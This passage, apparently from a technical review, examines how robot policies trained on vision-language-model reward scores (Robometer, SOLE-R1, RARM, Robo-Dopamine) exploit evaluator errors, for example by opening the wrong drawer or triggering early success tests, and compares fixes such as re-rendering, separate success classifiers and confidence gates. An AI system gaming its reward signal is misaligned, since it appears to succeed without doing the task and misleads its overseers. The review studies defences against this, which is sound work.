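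On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training with the new score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. On the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had become more common, the arm ended with 82% success and no wrong stacks. On the real arm, the wrong-object rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with ordinary Robometer scores.

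The fix came from resetting the objects, since rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any object not named in the task moved by more than 1 mm, cut the number of successes to 25 out of 512 attempts. The starting policy had 88 successes, but 85 of them had nudged another drawer. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" also failed, because it ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

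Re-rendering needs a simulator that can move objects back and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides side effects, since an arm that opens both drawers gets the same score as one that opens only the correct one. That suits this task, but it would be a poor choice if the other object were a glass of water that the arm could spill.

### Perceived success and true success

The policies in the drawer task could already open a drawer some of the time. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the robot started from random movements and had no demonstrations or task reward, so it learned only from the evaluator's score. The evaluator, also called SOLE-R1, is an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model. It receives the first frame, recent frames and its last estimate, writes a short explanation of what has changed, and gives a progress score from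 −100 to 100.

The robot receives this score, clipped and scaled, as a raw reward at every step. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping but found the raw score sufficient. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with seven for those trained with GPT-5 and five for those trained with Gemini.

To find out why robots failed, the team compared two numbers for each task. Perceived success is the evaluator's highest progress score in each episode, averaged over episodes. True success is the same average computed from the simulator's own reward. High perceived success with low true success means the robot found a way to raise the score without doing the task. If both are low, the evaluator scores the failure correctly but gives the robot too little guidance to improve.

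Failures with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 were mostly of the first kind, while those with SOLE-R1 were mostly of the second. Perceived success is based on the highest score in an episode, so it also counts brief false positives, which the plain difference would cancel.

Three kinds of error recurred in all the evaluators:

- They missed brief events, such as a latch releasing between two frames.
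- They misjudged an object's state when the view was incomplete, for example when the gripper hid whether it had grasped the object.
- They gave partial credit for appearances, such as a gripper near a handle that it had not pulled.

The team reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main cause. For the general-purpose models, the most common cause was the evaluator reporting success when the images showed otherwise.

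| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Unclear object state | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Credit for appearances | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025, so the figures may overstate how easily a robot could fool their successors.

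SOLE-R1's resistance seems to come partly from training on realistic failures, which the team made by inserting random actions into successful simulated attempts. Some of these attempts then recovered. Robots exploited the model's mistakes much more often when it was trained only on successful videos and videos with reversed sections. Removing the written explanations instead made the score flatter and noisier, so more robots failed for lack of guidance.

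### A separate judge of success

A false positive does less damage when task completion is measured separately from the evaluator. If a sensor on the middle drawer supplies the task reward and the evaluator supplies only the discounted difference, opening the upper drawer can't become the best policy. A misleading potential may still slow learning, as it did in the earlier test with deliberately wrong labels.

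Such a judge can be simple. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Using its output as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. From the same starting policy, Robometer raised success by 8.4 points but also raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. But the classifier had an advantage because its training examples included attempts by policies that had already learned to exploit a learned reward.

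Robometer's published training recipe uses one model both to compute the progress reward and to determine when the episode ends, based on the model's predicted probability of success. Each step carries a penalty of 1, which is at least as large as the progress reward, so the robot gains by ending the episode early.

Luo and colleagues applied this success test to 4,464 drawer attempts from the smaller experiment. 89% of wrong-object failures passed, compared with 73% of successes. The failures also passed earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. An arm that opens the wrong drawer is therefore more likely to pass the test and accumulates fewer step penalties.

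Potential-based shaping would not correct this, because it would only preserve the best policy for passing the test. If passing earned a reward of 1, at the rates above, opening the upper drawer would earn 0.89 on average and opening the middle one 0.73. Discounting would widen the gap by favouring the earlier reward. Robo-Dopamine has the same risk when it counts a task as done at an estimated progress of 0.95.

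### Confidence gates and consistency checks

Some systems try to withhold reward when the evaluator is likely to be wrong. RARM does this by ignoring weak matches between the robot's recent frames and the clips of its demonstration. To set the threshold for a clip, Yang and colleagues compare the demonstration with itself, take the best match score for that clip, and subtract 0.5.

This gate targets unfamiliar images, so it may not stop an exploit that looks like the demonstration. Yang and colleagues successfully trained a robot with a demonstration whose object differed in colour and shape from the robot's. The same tolerance for differences could produce a confident match when the robot acts on the wrong object, although they did not test this.

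RARM's reward is also not policy-invariant. Each new record in progress earns 1, whatever its size, and the robot keeps that reward even if it later loses progress. An attempt that passes ten clips one at a time earns 10, while one that jumps straight to the tenth earns 1. In simulation, the robot also received 5 for true success and lost 0.5 per step. These rewards favour finishing, but whether a slow near miss can outscore a quick success depends on the weight on the progress reward.

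RARM worked well on a real two-armed robot. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials, before training and after 90 training attempts with each reward.

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

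The hand-over result shows that a detailed learned reward can be worse than a plain success signal. We can't credit RARM's advantage to the gate alone, because its evaluator and reward rule also differ from Robometer's. In simulation, removing the gate slowed learning on both tasks where the team tried it, and so did making the gate too strict.

Robo-Dopamine has an optional check that compares two progress estimates from the same model. The forward estimate F measures progress from the starting images, and the backward estimate B measures how far the current view is from the goal images. Tan and colleagues expect the two to disagree in situations unlike the training data. The program computes their mean M and a weight

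w = exp(−α (|B − F| / M)²)

where α sets how strict the check is, and a tiny constant added to M prevents division by zero. The new progress estimate is

Φ_new = Φ_old + (w/2)(M − Φ_old + D)

where D is the model's prediction of the change since the previous step. Suppose the old estimate is 0.30, D is 0.10 and α is 5. If F = 0.9 and B = 0.3, the weight is 0.007 and the estimate stays at 0.30. If both are 0.9, the weight is 1 and the estimate jumps to 0.65. It keeps moving towards 0.9 if the robot stays there, so a mistake that both estimates share gets through within a few steps.

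The check does not break policy invariance by itself, because each moment still has a single progress value. However, Robo-Dopamine also uses the filtered estimate to determine whether progress has reached 0.95, so the check changes the task reward. It may block some false successes, but also delay or prevent the reward for a real success in an unfamiliar scene.

Holding the old value also keeps progress too high if the robot drops a part and the two estimates disagree about the result. RARM's estimate never falls. Tan and colleagues' main ablation study doesn't include the check, so it doesn't measure how many exploits the check prevents. It does show that adapting the evaluator to the task with one human demonstration raised average success on three real tasks from 63.2% to 85.0%. The team reports that the unadapted model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.
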